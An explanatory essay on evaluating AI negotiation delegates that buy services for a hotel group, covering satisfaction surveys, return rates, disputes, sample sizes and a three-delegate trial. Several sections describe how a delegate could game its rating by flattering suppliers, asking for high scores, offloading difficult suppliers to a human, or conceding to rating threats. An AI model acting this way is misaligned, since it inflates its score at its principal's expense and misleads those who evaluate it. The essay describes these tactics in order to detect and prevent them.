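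In experiments that Cheng and co-authors reported the same year, people rated flattering replies higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Flattery could therefore raise a delegate's scores for both satisfaction and willingness to deal again, in which case the two measures would agree but both be wrong. The people in those experiments were asking for advice, though, and a supplier with $6,000 at stake may be less swayed by flattery.

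A delegate might flatter the owner by telling her that she is the toughest negotiator it has met all year. If it tells 300 other suppliers the same thing, a text search will find the repeated sentence. The ratings may also be high the next morning but lower three months later, when the compliment has worn off and the contract still applies. To measure the effect, the group can instruct the delegate to leave out personal compliments with a random half of its suppliers. If those suppliers give lower ratings but just as many of them come back, the compliments raised the ratings without improving the relationship.

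A developer who wants to train on supplier ratings should keep some measures out of the training. For example, the developer could train on next-morning satisfaction, while the evaluator uses the three-month survey, the return rate and the check of promises against instructions. If the training score rises with every round and the other measures don't change, the delegate is learning to raise that score without improving what it is meant to measure.

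### Asking for a good rating

*The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback* (Harvard Business Review, 2011), by the consultant Rob Markey, describes his purchase of a luxury car. He was very happy with it until the salesman showed him the survey that head office would be sending, circled two questions, and explained that he could lose his bonus and his access to the best cars over a single score below 10 on either.

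A delegate can ask a supplier for a high score in one line at the end of a chat. Such requests are easy to find by searching the transcript for "rating" or "survey". A sudden increase in 7s, with few 5s and 6s, would be another sign. The simplest countermeasure is to leave the survey out of the delegate's instructions, which makes the delegate less likely to mention it. The outside firm that collects the answers can also ask suppliers whether anyone requested a particular score.

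The way the group combines the scores can make begging for high scores more attractive. Enterprise, the car rental company, used the percentage of customers who gave the top score. If the hotel group copied this, persuading a supplier to change a 6 to a 7 would raise the percentage, but turning a furious supplier's 1 into a 5 would not. The group should publish how many suppliers gave each score.

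### Avoiding difficult suppliers

Suppose a delegate has 50 suppliers, of whom 40 would rate it 6 and 10 would rate it 3, for an average of 5.4. If it hands the 10 difficult ones over to the purchasing manager after a few messages, its average rises to 6.0 and the manager's falls.

Hauser and Katz describe a cruder form of gaming in call centres, where service firms measured how many calls each employee answered per hour and how often customers had to hold. The numbers improved dramatically, but customers were still dissatisfied. Employees rushed them, avoided transferring calls even when they didn't know the answer, and sometimes hung up as soon as they picked up.

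A delegate does the equivalent when it declares an impasse too soon or sends a supplier to a human whenever the conversation turns unpleasant. The evaluator can look for handovers that cluster among suppliers who gave low ratings in earlier years. The group can also assign suppliers at random and count each supplier's rating towards the delegate that first received her, whoever finished the negotiation. In the example above, the ten difficult suppliers would stay in the delegate's average, and handing them over would raise it only if the manager treated them better. This is better than banning handovers, which would do harm because a delegate should sometimes ask for help.

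The call centres found a better measure by recording what each customer called about. After six months, they found that 23% of all calls were about a problem the same customer had raised before. Satisfaction finally began to improve when the firm worked to reduce that share. The hotel group could count how many suppliers get in touch within a month to ask about something the negotiation should have settled. A delegate that rushes its suppliers, or brushes off their questions with a compliment, would have trouble keeping that number low.

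### The vendor and the purchasing department

The people responsible for a delegate's score have more ways to raise it than the delegate does. For example, they may decide which suppliers receive the survey. Some Enterprise branches were rumoured to change a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers so that the company's surveyors couldn't reach them. Harvard Business Review also describes a clerk who circled the survey invitation on receipts, apparently only for cheerful customers, and asked them to mention her by name.

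Wrong numbers and opt-outs should be about equally common among suppliers who did well and suppliers who did badly. If 2% of the suppliers with quick, friendly transcripts are unreachable, but 15% of those with long, angry ones are, somebody has probably edited the contact list. The outside firm can prevent this by taking contact details from the accounts department. Those are harder to falsify unnoticed, because a supplier will soon complain if its payments go to the wrong address.

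Someone who can't choose which suppliers the outside firm surveys may still be able to choose when it surveys them, unless the firm keeps to its fixed schedule. A sign of this is a delay that depends on how the negotiation went. For example, the firm might contact satisfied suppliers the next day and annoyed ones a month later.

A subtler way to raise the score is to change the question. A vendor might suggest replacing "How satisfied were you with the negotiation?" with "How satisfied were you with the speed and convenience of the negotiation?", and suppliers who resent the price may still admit that the negotiation was quick. The average then jumps in the week of the change, while the answers to the other questions stay the same. Some changes may improve the question, so the group shouldn't refuse them all. For three months, it can give the old wording to a random half of its suppliers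 and the new wording to the other half. The difference between the two halves' scores is the effect of the wording, and the group should allow for it when comparing new scores with those from earlier years.

Dispute counts are just as easy to game. The purchasing department can require a signed form, a copy of the contract and a reply within ten days before it accepts a complaint. Formal disputes will fall, but the accounts department will get more disputed invoices and angry phone calls. The group should collect records of those too. It can also have someone from another department try to file a complaint every few months and note how long it takes.

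The definition of a dispute can also be gamed. Hauser and Katz retell a case from the management scholar Steven Kerr, in which a firm counted how many times an employee was absent but not for how long. Someone who missed Monday and was going to miss Friday could record one absence instead of two by staying away all week. If the hotel group counts disputes but not their severity, a manager can improve the record by letting a supplier's five complaints build into one large dispute, even though this harms the relationship. Weighting disputes by severity helps if someone other than the manager assigns the weights.

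Tying pay to such scores can still make sense, and Markey thinks that most companies eventually should do it. Enterprise's branches attacked its survey when they got low scores, and the company spent years refining the method and learning to prevent gaming before its staff trusted the results. A hotel group that has just installed its first delegate hasn't had that time. If it pays the vendor by supplier satisfaction from the first month, it will be testing the delegate and the survey together, and the vendor will have a reason to find the survey's weaknesses before the group does.

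### Threats from the supplier

A supplier who knows that her rating of the negotiator matters can also use it to bargain. If the offer is $94,000, she might write that she will give the negotiator a 1 unless the price goes up. She states her demand before the deal is made, whereas an eBay buyer who retaliates does so after the sale.

Her threat is powerful if the delegate's reward includes her rating. At $3,000 a point, the weight that made listening worthwhile in the example above, a drop from 6 to 1 lowers the delegate's reward by $15,000. Raising the price to the group's limit of $104,000 lowers it by only $10,000. A delegate that believed her and cared only about its reward would therefore give in to the blackmail and give up the group's whole share of the surplus.

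The group can avoid this by using the weighted sum only to compare delegates afterwards, and by instructing the delegate to negotiate as if no survey existed. Suppliers should know, before the first offer, that the delegate can't see individual ratings and has no authority to bargain over them. A supplier then gains nothing by threatening the delegate with a bad rating. To detect any threats that do occur, the evaluator can look for a mention of the survey followed within a few messages by a concession, then compare the prices in those negotiations with prices for similar suppliers who made no threat.

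Throwing out every rating that follows such a message would be a mistake. An owner who says "I'll have to tell them that you ignored my question about Sundays" may be giving the delegate a fair warning. Discarding her rating would also give the delegate a reason to provoke people into sending such warnings. Readers who don't know the rating can decide from the transcript whether she was demanding money or describing a grievance, and the group can report the average with and without the ratings that follow messages these readers classify as threats.

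### Trading ratings

A supplier and a vendor may also both gain from a better score. Suppose the hotel group pays the vendor $200 for each rating point. The supplier's owner can raise her rating from 5 to 7 at no cost, which earns the vendor another $400. If the vendor gives her something worth less than $400, such as a free subscription to its software, both are better off and the group has paid $400 more for an inflated rating.

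Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt (1997), in *Side payments in marketing*, prove a general version of this for employees. When one group of employees rates another and the firm rewards people according to the ratings, there is almost always an incentive for side payments. They also show that these payments need not reduce the firm's profit, because the firm can in theory revise its rewards to factor them out. They therefore suggest that managers might reconsider costly efforts to police such payments.

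The hotel group shouldn't take too much comfort from this. In the paper's example, a sales force rates the support staff who help it, and the firm sets both groups' pay. The sales force is rewarded for sales or customer satisfaction, so it has some interest in getting real help. A hotel group doesn't set the laundry owner's pay, and she may have no stake in whether the group's software is any good.

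Favours needn't involve money. *Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers* recounts a case in which one department had to reduce the number of defects that the next department found in its work. As a favour, the second department found fewer and passed the defects on to final assembly, where they cost more to fix. Similarly, a hotel manager who wants few disputes on his record might stop reporting torn sheets if the supplier stops complaining about late payments. Both sides would then have a low dispute rate, but guests would still get torn sheets. The evaluator can detect this by checking records that neither party controls, such as guests' complaints and the group's spending on replacement linen.

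If the hotel group also scores its suppliers, the delegate and the owner can promise each other good scores. The two sets of scores will then match more closely than the quality of the work would explain. Hiding each side's score from the other makes such a deal hard to enforce, as it did on the marketplaces that hid ratings. When the counterpart is an AI system, text in the negotiation can also influence the score it gives the delegate.

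In 1995, Zettelmeyer and Hauser reported many cases in which people gave uniformly high scores when the person they rated learned the score and who had given it, and management never questioned it. Hauser and colleagues suggest attaching consequences for the rater to high ratings. Management could ask about a long run of top marks, or expect better results from a department that says it gets excellent support. In one of their formal schemes, instead of filling in a form, the rater chooses how much of her own bonus will depend on the results, and the firm infers from her choice how much she values the help she received.

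The hotel group could adapt this to its suppliers by offering the owner two versions of the next contract. One pays $94,000. The other pays $90,000, plus an $8,000 bonus if the group's housekeeping managers judge the service to be good. If she expects to do good work, the second is worth more to her only if she thinks the managers are more likely than not to judge her fairly. Choosing it as a favour to the vendor could cost her $4,000. Her choice reflects trust in the hotel group rather than fondness for its software, but it also depends on how much risk she can bear. A small laundry with a loan to repay may take the fixed $94,000 however much it trusts the group. The group should therefore compare the choices of suppliers it assigned to different delegates at random, and not read too much into any one choice.

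## From scores to a judgement of the delegate

The hotel group eventually has to choose a delegate. Suppose it now buys for a whole chain and has 750 small suppliers of window cleaning, flowers, minor repairs and the like. It has used delegate A for a year, and two vendors are offering delegates B and C. For a typical contract, the group would pay up to $5,000 and the supplier would accept as little as $4,000, so each deal has a surplus of $1,000.

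### Setting up the trial

The group assigns 250 suppliers to each delegate by lot. If the purchasing department chose instead, it would probably keep the most delicate relationships away from the newcomers. A random draw can still give one delegate too many dependent suppliers, so the group should first sort its suppliers by contract size and dependence, then draw within each category. Every supplier counts towards the delegate she was assigned, whatever happens afterwards.

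AI counterparts allow an even fairer arrangement, since real suppliers won't negotiate the same contract three times. In the contest that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, every agent met every other agent, so none could rank higher just because it faced easier opponents.

A rating of 5.8 means little without a comparison, so the trial includes Delegate A, which negotiates in the same months and market as the other two. The purchasing manager could also negotiate with a fourth group of suppliers. They would know they were dealing with a person, which would make their ratings harder to compare with the others, but his deals would show how much the hotel group has been willing to give up for a good relationship.

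People and software can also reach the same total surplus in different ways, which the surplus alone would not show. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update their estimates of the other players from what they observe) in a trading game. The people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. The Bayesian agents maximised surplus, but other players often rejected their offers, which could hurt them where reputation matters. According to the summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents*, people and language models reached about the same total surplus, but the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and were rejected more often.

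So the group writes down its limit before each negotiation, then logs every offer, the final terms, the number of rounds and, after an impasse, who walked away and over what. Liang and Xu recorded similar measures for their simulated supply contract: how often the agents agreed, how many rounds they took, what share of the possible surplus they realised, and how much of it was left after a deduction for delay. If each day of talking reduces the remaining surplus by 2%, an agreement that realises the full $1,000 after ten days is worth about $817.

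The survey goes out on the fixed schedule, and returns and disputes come in over the following year. The ratings below are averages of the answers to the SVI's eight rapport questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that every supplier answers and every negotiation ends in a deal.

### How many ratings to collect

The figure of 250 comes from a calculation like the one for disputes. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the group wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points between two delegates. The number of ratings it needs for each delegate is

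$$n=\frac{2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times 1.2^2}{0.3^2}\approx 250$$

Detecting half that difference would take four times as many.

A group with fewer suppliers and more frequent orders could collect five ratings from each. But an owner who dislikes haggling with software will dislike it all five times, so her ratings are correlated. If the correlation is 0.4, the required number grows by a factor of

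$$1+(5-1)\times 0.4=2.6$$

which makes about 650 ratings from 130 suppliers. Five ratings each therefore nearly halve the number of suppliers, at the price of 400 more negotiations and questionnaires per delegate. An evaluator who forgets the factor and stops at 250 ratings from 50 suppliers has about as much information as 96 independent ratings would give.

The same correlation helps if each supplier deals with both delegates, because her general dislike of software cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one rating from the other. About 150 suppliers, each rating both delegates once, would then be enough. The first negotiation may affect the second rating, so the evaluator should randomise the order.

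Vaccaro and colleagues chose their sample size by simulating 1,000 competitions at each of several sizes, from 5 to 5,000 negotiations per agent, drawing at random from 200 preliminary-round negotiations per agent. With 100 to 200, the same agent usually won at least 95% of the time. That is fewer than 250, but they wanted a consistent winner, while the hotel group wants to detect a gap of a given size. For the part of the contest with human counterparts, they estimated that a reliable ranking needed at least 100 negotiations per agent. The early version of their paper reports 1,550 in all, or about eight for each of the 197 finalists if spread evenly.

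Testing three delegates against each other takes three comparisons, each with its own chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 5%, the hotel group would need about 335 ratings per delegate, so its trial is slightly too small. The group with 40 suppliers has 20 ratings per delegate, so it can reliably detect only a difference of more than a full point. It would do better to read transcripts.

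### Taking out the concessions

These are the results of the trial:

| | Delegate A | Delegate B | Delegate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $4,480 | $4,600 | $4,490 |
| Share of the surplus conceded | 48% | 60% | 49% |
| Average rating | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Rating corrected to an equal split | 5.20 | 5.30 | 5.75 |

B has the highest rating, but its suppliers also got $600 of the surplus, compared with $480 for A's. The last row estimates what each delegate's rating would have been if it had conceded exactly half. Suppose each percentage point conceded adds 0.05 to a rating. Then

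$$\text{corrected rating}=\text{rating}-0.05\times(\text{percentage conceded}-50)$$

B's corrected rating is 5.8 − 0.05 × 10, or 5.30. Its lead over A shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, so B gained most of that lead by spending the hotel group's money. C's lead over A hardly changes.

The difficult part is finding the 0.05. The group could check whether suppliers with better prices gave higher ratings, but a delegate may concede most to the suppliers it has already annoyed, which would make money look less effective than it is. It is safer to vary the concession at random. In a pilot with delegate A, the group could set the target price $100 higher for a random half of the suppliers. If that half concedes nothing else and rates A 0.5 points higher, each percentage point is worth 0.05. (Some of the 0.5 may come from the easier conversation that a higher target allows.)

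With 250 suppliers in each half of the pilot, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07. After the correction, B still leads A by 0.34 if the value is 0.03, but A leads B by 0.14 if it is 0.07, so the group can't tell which of the two is better at winning suppliers over. C leads both at either value, and its corrected lead over B is probably between 0.1 and 0.8 when chance variation in the ratings is also included.

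The formula also assumes that each percentage point of the surplus matters equally to suppliers. If most suppliers expected half of the surplus, the two points that bring A up to 50% may matter more to them than the next ten. A pilot with several target prices would show whether they do.

### What the goodwill cost

B conceded $120 more per deal than A and got 0.7 more rating points, which is about $171 a point. C conceded $10 more than A and got 0.6 more points, or about $17 a point. Switching from C to B would cost another $110 per deal for 0.1 more points, or $1,100 a point.

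Whether $171 is too much for a rating point depends on the principal. Few purchasing managers could put a dollar value on a rating point, but they can choose between two finished deals. In one, the group pays $4,480 and the supplier rates the negotiation 5.1. In the other, the group pays $4,540 and the supplier rates it 5.8. If the managers prefer the second deal, the evaluator raises that deal's price until they prefer the first. If they would pay $60 extra for the additional 0.7 points but not $90, a rating point is worth between $86 and $129 to them, and B overpaid at $171.

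The answer doesn't have to be this precise. C is the best choice for any principal who would pay between $17 and $1,100 for a rating point, so one or two easy questions would be enough here.

In this calculation the evaluator should use the *uncorrected* ratings. The correction has already removed the goodwill that B bought, so using the corrected 5.30 and also charging B for the $120 would penalise it twice for the same concession. The corrected ratings are for judging how well a delegate wins people over at a given price.

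Managers will find the choice easier if they know what a rating predicts, such as how many suppliers with a rating of 5.8 return. The evaluator should ask separately about suppliers whose goodwill matters a lot, such as the laundry, and those whose goodwill hardly matters. The person who relies on the laundry for clean sheets, for example on the day of a wedding, should also have a say.

The labels on the deals can affect which one people choose. In the experiments of *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, people chose an option that was bad for them more often when it was labelled "Agreement" than when it was labelled "Option A". They also avoided a good option more often when it was labelled "Impasse". If the evaluator includes a failed negotiation among the choices, that choice should have a neutral label and a plain statement of what the group would pay elsewhere.

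Instructions about style are a poor substitute for these choices, because a principal may be wrong about what a style achieves. Jeong, Minson and colleagues, in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, found that offers in tough and firm language drew better counteroffers than offers in warm and friendly language. In their laboratory experiment, the counterparts of tough negotiators were no less satisfied and didn't enjoy the interaction any less. Yet people predicted that warm negotiators would be better liked and get better terms. A hotel group that tells its delegate to be warm might therefore get worse terms and no extra goodwill.

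The higher ratings of warm agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest don't necessarily contradict this, because the raters were AI systems and warmth was present throughout an agent's instructions.

### Where the correction misleads

A concession can save money if it brings suppliers back. Suppose the hotel group spends $1,500 to find and train each new supplier. B concedes an extra $120 per deal, or $12,000 per 100 suppliers, which the group recovers if eight more of them return than would have returned to A. Confirming a rise in the return rate from 70% to 78% would take about 470 suppliers per delegate, so the trial could easily miss it. The group should report both ratings and not treat everything the correction removes as waste.

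Calculating the share conceded also requires the supplier's limit, which she has good reason to keep private. When price is the only issue, randomly assigning suppliers to delegates avoids this problem. The suppliers' limits should then be about the same on average for each delegate, so B's extra $120 is a fair measure even if nobody knows whether it conceded 60% or 75% of the surplus.

Correcting for concessions is harder when a negotiation covers several issues. Paying a florist within ten days might cost the hotel group $10 and be worth $200 to her if she has an overdraft. A delegate that finds such a term has done its job well, but a correction based on the florist's gain would treat it as if it had been too generous. The correction should therefore be based on what a concession costs the principal.

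Impasses can overturn the comparison, and they are common. According to AMBA & BGA's *How To Overcome Negotiation Impasses*, a 2020 analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations found that 55% ended without a deal. In a survey, respondents reported that 29% of their most recent negotiations ended the same way. Yet much of the research on negotiation ignores impasses. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) warn in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* that this may have biased earlier findings, and they allowed for impasses in their own study.

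Suppose A reaches a deal in 70% of its negotiations, B in 90% and C in 85%. When a negotiation ends without a deal, the hotel group gets none of the $1,000.

| | Delegate A | Delegate B | Delegate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's gain per deal | $520 | $400 | $510 |
| Share of negotiations that end in a deal | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| Group's gain per negotiation | $364 | $360 | $434 |

B's extra cost falls from $120 per deal to $4 per negotiation. For a principal who cares at all about relationships, B is now clearly better than A, although C is still better than both. The table somewhat overstates A's losses, because the negotiations that fail are probably those with less surplus available.

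Columbia Business School describes a human parallel in research by Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Anyi Ma and others. Women asked for less than men, but they avoided impasses and did better than men when the negotiators had weak alternatives.

### Giving in and trading

Some people habitually concede too much because they fear damaging a relationship. Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008), in *Negotiators who give too much*, connect this to *unmitigated communion*, a concern for others without a balancing concern for oneself. They link it to anxiety about relationships and to economic costs, both when negotiators divide a fixed sum and when they could enlarge it. The cost in the second case is easy to overlook, because someone who gives way at the first sign of displeasure may never find out that the other side would happily have offered something in return.

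A delegate can develop the same habit without feeling anxious. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over ten terms of a car deal, including the price, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored each party's outcome from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal outcome.

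When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044, compared with negotiations in which neither side had one. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but a good negotiator should have gained from the information. Sellers usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, then gave her what she wanted. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

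(Even the buyer's gain depends on leaving out impasses. Those averages apparently cover only completed deals, and 22% of negotiations failed when the seller had the list, compared with 13% when nobody did. If an impasse counts as zero, the buyer's average barely moves, from 0.566 to 0.561. The difference in failures could itself be chance.)

To see whether an agent was trading or only accommodating, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers each time it changed its offer:

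$$c=\sum_f \max(0,\ d_f\,\Delta_f)\qquad g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in a term between one offer and the next, with the full range of each term scaled to 1. In the formula for the concession $c$, $d_f$ is 1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of term $f$ and −1 if it believes she wants less. The formula adds up every move towards what she seems to want. The agent's gain $g$ is the average move on its $K$ most important terms, counted as positive when it helps the agent. The sign of $\theta_k$, the weight the agent puts on term $k$, gives the direction that helps.

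Suppose the laundry's owner wants faster payment, and the hotel group cares most about price and Sunday opening. The delegate shortens the payment period by 0.3 of its range and asks for nothing. Then $c$ is 0.3 and $g$ is 0. If it offers the same payment terms in return for Sunday opening, $c$ is still 0.3, but $g$ is (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. The owner may be equally pleased with both offers, in which case she would rate them the same.

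In the car negotiations, $g$ was typically near zero or negative when an agent made a concession. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get less for its concessions. Telling the agents to write down what they would give and ask for before every offer did not make the deals more efficient, and among agents with full information the share of impasses rose from 13% to 20%. The models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, so newer delegates may trade better.

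For the hotel group, a $g$ of zero is a reason to read the transcript before marking the delegate down. The scores in the car experiment cover a single deal, so every uncompensated concession looks like a mistake, but a hotel group might want its delegate to do a good laundry an occasional favour. A reader should look for a reason that the group would accept. B was giving in if it raised its offer by $50 every time a supplier mentioned her thin margins, but the group might itself have raised the offer once for a florist who had twice delivered on a public holiday.

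The evaluator can also find out why a delegate concedes by having it negotiate with scripted counterparts. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, fixes how the counterpart behaves but hides the counterpart's private information from the delegate. An evaluator can then trace a poor result to a wrong inference, badly controlled concessions, an overreaction to the counterpart's tone or a broken rule.

### When the measures disagree

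Since nobody will read all 750 transcripts, the evaluator should start with those where two measures conflict, then add a few chosen at random from each delegate to see what an ordinary negotiation looks like.

**High satisfaction with ordinary terms.** C's suppliers got only $10 more than A's but rated it 0.6 points higher. C may have listened better, but it may also have opened with offers so low that suppliers were pleased with the final price. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes simulated price negotiations in which the seller opened with an *anchor*, an extreme first figure that pulls the outcome towards it. Buyers got worse results than without the anchor, yet those running on GPT-4o and Llama 3 reported higher satisfaction, and with two other models satisfaction fell only a little. The paper attributes this to buyers seeing the drop in price from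 the anchor as their own success.

If C typically opens at $4,100 and A at $4,300, the hotel group can have C open at $4,300 with a random half of its next suppliers. If C's advantage disappears in that half, it came from the lower opening offer. The group may not mind, but it should know this before crediting C with building trust.

Suppose C's suppliers report high satisfaction, but only 55% of those who have the chance come back, compared with 70% of A's. Flattery may have worn off, suppliers may have later seen through a misleading statement, or the contract may have proved harder to fulfil than it sounded. A change in the market can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both delegates. The evaluator should compare the transcripts of satisfied suppliers who left with those of satisfied suppliers who stayed, and telephone some who left. Until the hotel group has an explanation,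 it should give the return rates more weight than the satisfaction ratings.

When suppliers report **low satisfaction but return at a high rate**, the most informative ones are those with several other large customers. If they return too, the delegate is probably firm and honest, and suppliers complain about the price but accept it. If only suppliers that depend on the hotel group return, the group is relying on its market power and may lose them as soon as another chain opens nearby. A reader can partly distinguish the two cases by checking whether the delegate gave true reasons for its demands.

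**High satisfaction with many disputes** can mean that the delegate settles hard questions with vague terms. These are pleasant to negotiate, so suppliers give good ratings the next day, but they lead to arguments later in the year. A hotel and its customer may both accept "reasonable notice", for example, then disagree about it when the hotel calls on Saturday night about Sunday morning. But contented suppliers may also feel freer to raise small problems. If most of the disputes are about wording or promises, the delegate has a fault to correct. If they are minor and the two sides settle them quickly, the relationship may be very good.

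### An index, a standard or an alarm

The most obvious way to use the results is to combine them into a single number, a *weighted index*. If each rating point is valued at $100, a delegate's index is the money the group keeps per deal plus 100 times the delegate's uncorrected rating. That gives A 1,030, B 980 and C 1,080. The case for an index is that the group has to choose one delegate, and a ranking based on an explicit dollar value for goodwill is better than an impression based on an unstated one. Anyone who disagrees with the value can change it and see how the ranking changes. B, for instance, overtakes A at $171 a point.

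Adding more measures to an index causes problems, though. If it includes both satisfaction and repeat business, it may count the same goodwill twice. It also lets a delegate offset a lie by saving enough money. *TERMS-Bench* argues against reducing a negotiation benchmark to a single agreement rate. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* recommends looking at three things together: outcomes such as deal rate and surplus, the strategies an agent uses, and whether those strategies fit the intentions, risk appetite and norms of the person concerned.

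Under a *minimum standard*, the hotel group rejects any delegate below a certain rating and takes the cheapest of the rest. This suits a principal who only needs suppliers to remain willing to deal, and it gives nobody a reason to buy ratings above the minimum. It also works for conduct that the group won't accept at any price, such as inventing a rival's quote.

But a standard can make the group pass up an improvement that is worth its cost. If the standard is 5.0, the group picks A to save $10 per deal, although C's suppliers are 0.6 points happier. A delegate close to the standard can also miss it by chance. Even with 250 ratings, one whose true average is 5.1 would fall below 5.0 in about one trial in eleven.

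As a *trigger for inspection*, a score is used only to choose which transcripts someone reads. The group could flag each rating at least two points above or below the rating predicted from the price. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would be about 24 of a delegate's 250 negotiations, which one person can read in a day or two. Because the score doesn't settle anything by itself, it can be fairly noisy or even somewhat biased, and there is less to gain from gaming it. The drawbacks are the reading time and the false alarms. This method also produces no ranking, and a delegate that treats every supplier slightly badly may never be flagged.

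For everyday supervision, the hotel group should use the scores to choose which transcripts to read, because a wrong score would then waste an hour of reading rather than lose the group a supplier. When it chooses between delegates, it should first rule out any that fail a standard for honesty and kept promises, then rank the rest with an index that combines money and rating points. The index should value a rating point in money according to the choices the group's managers have made between deals. On the figures above, the group would choose C, provided C's transcripts contain nothing worse than a low opening offer.
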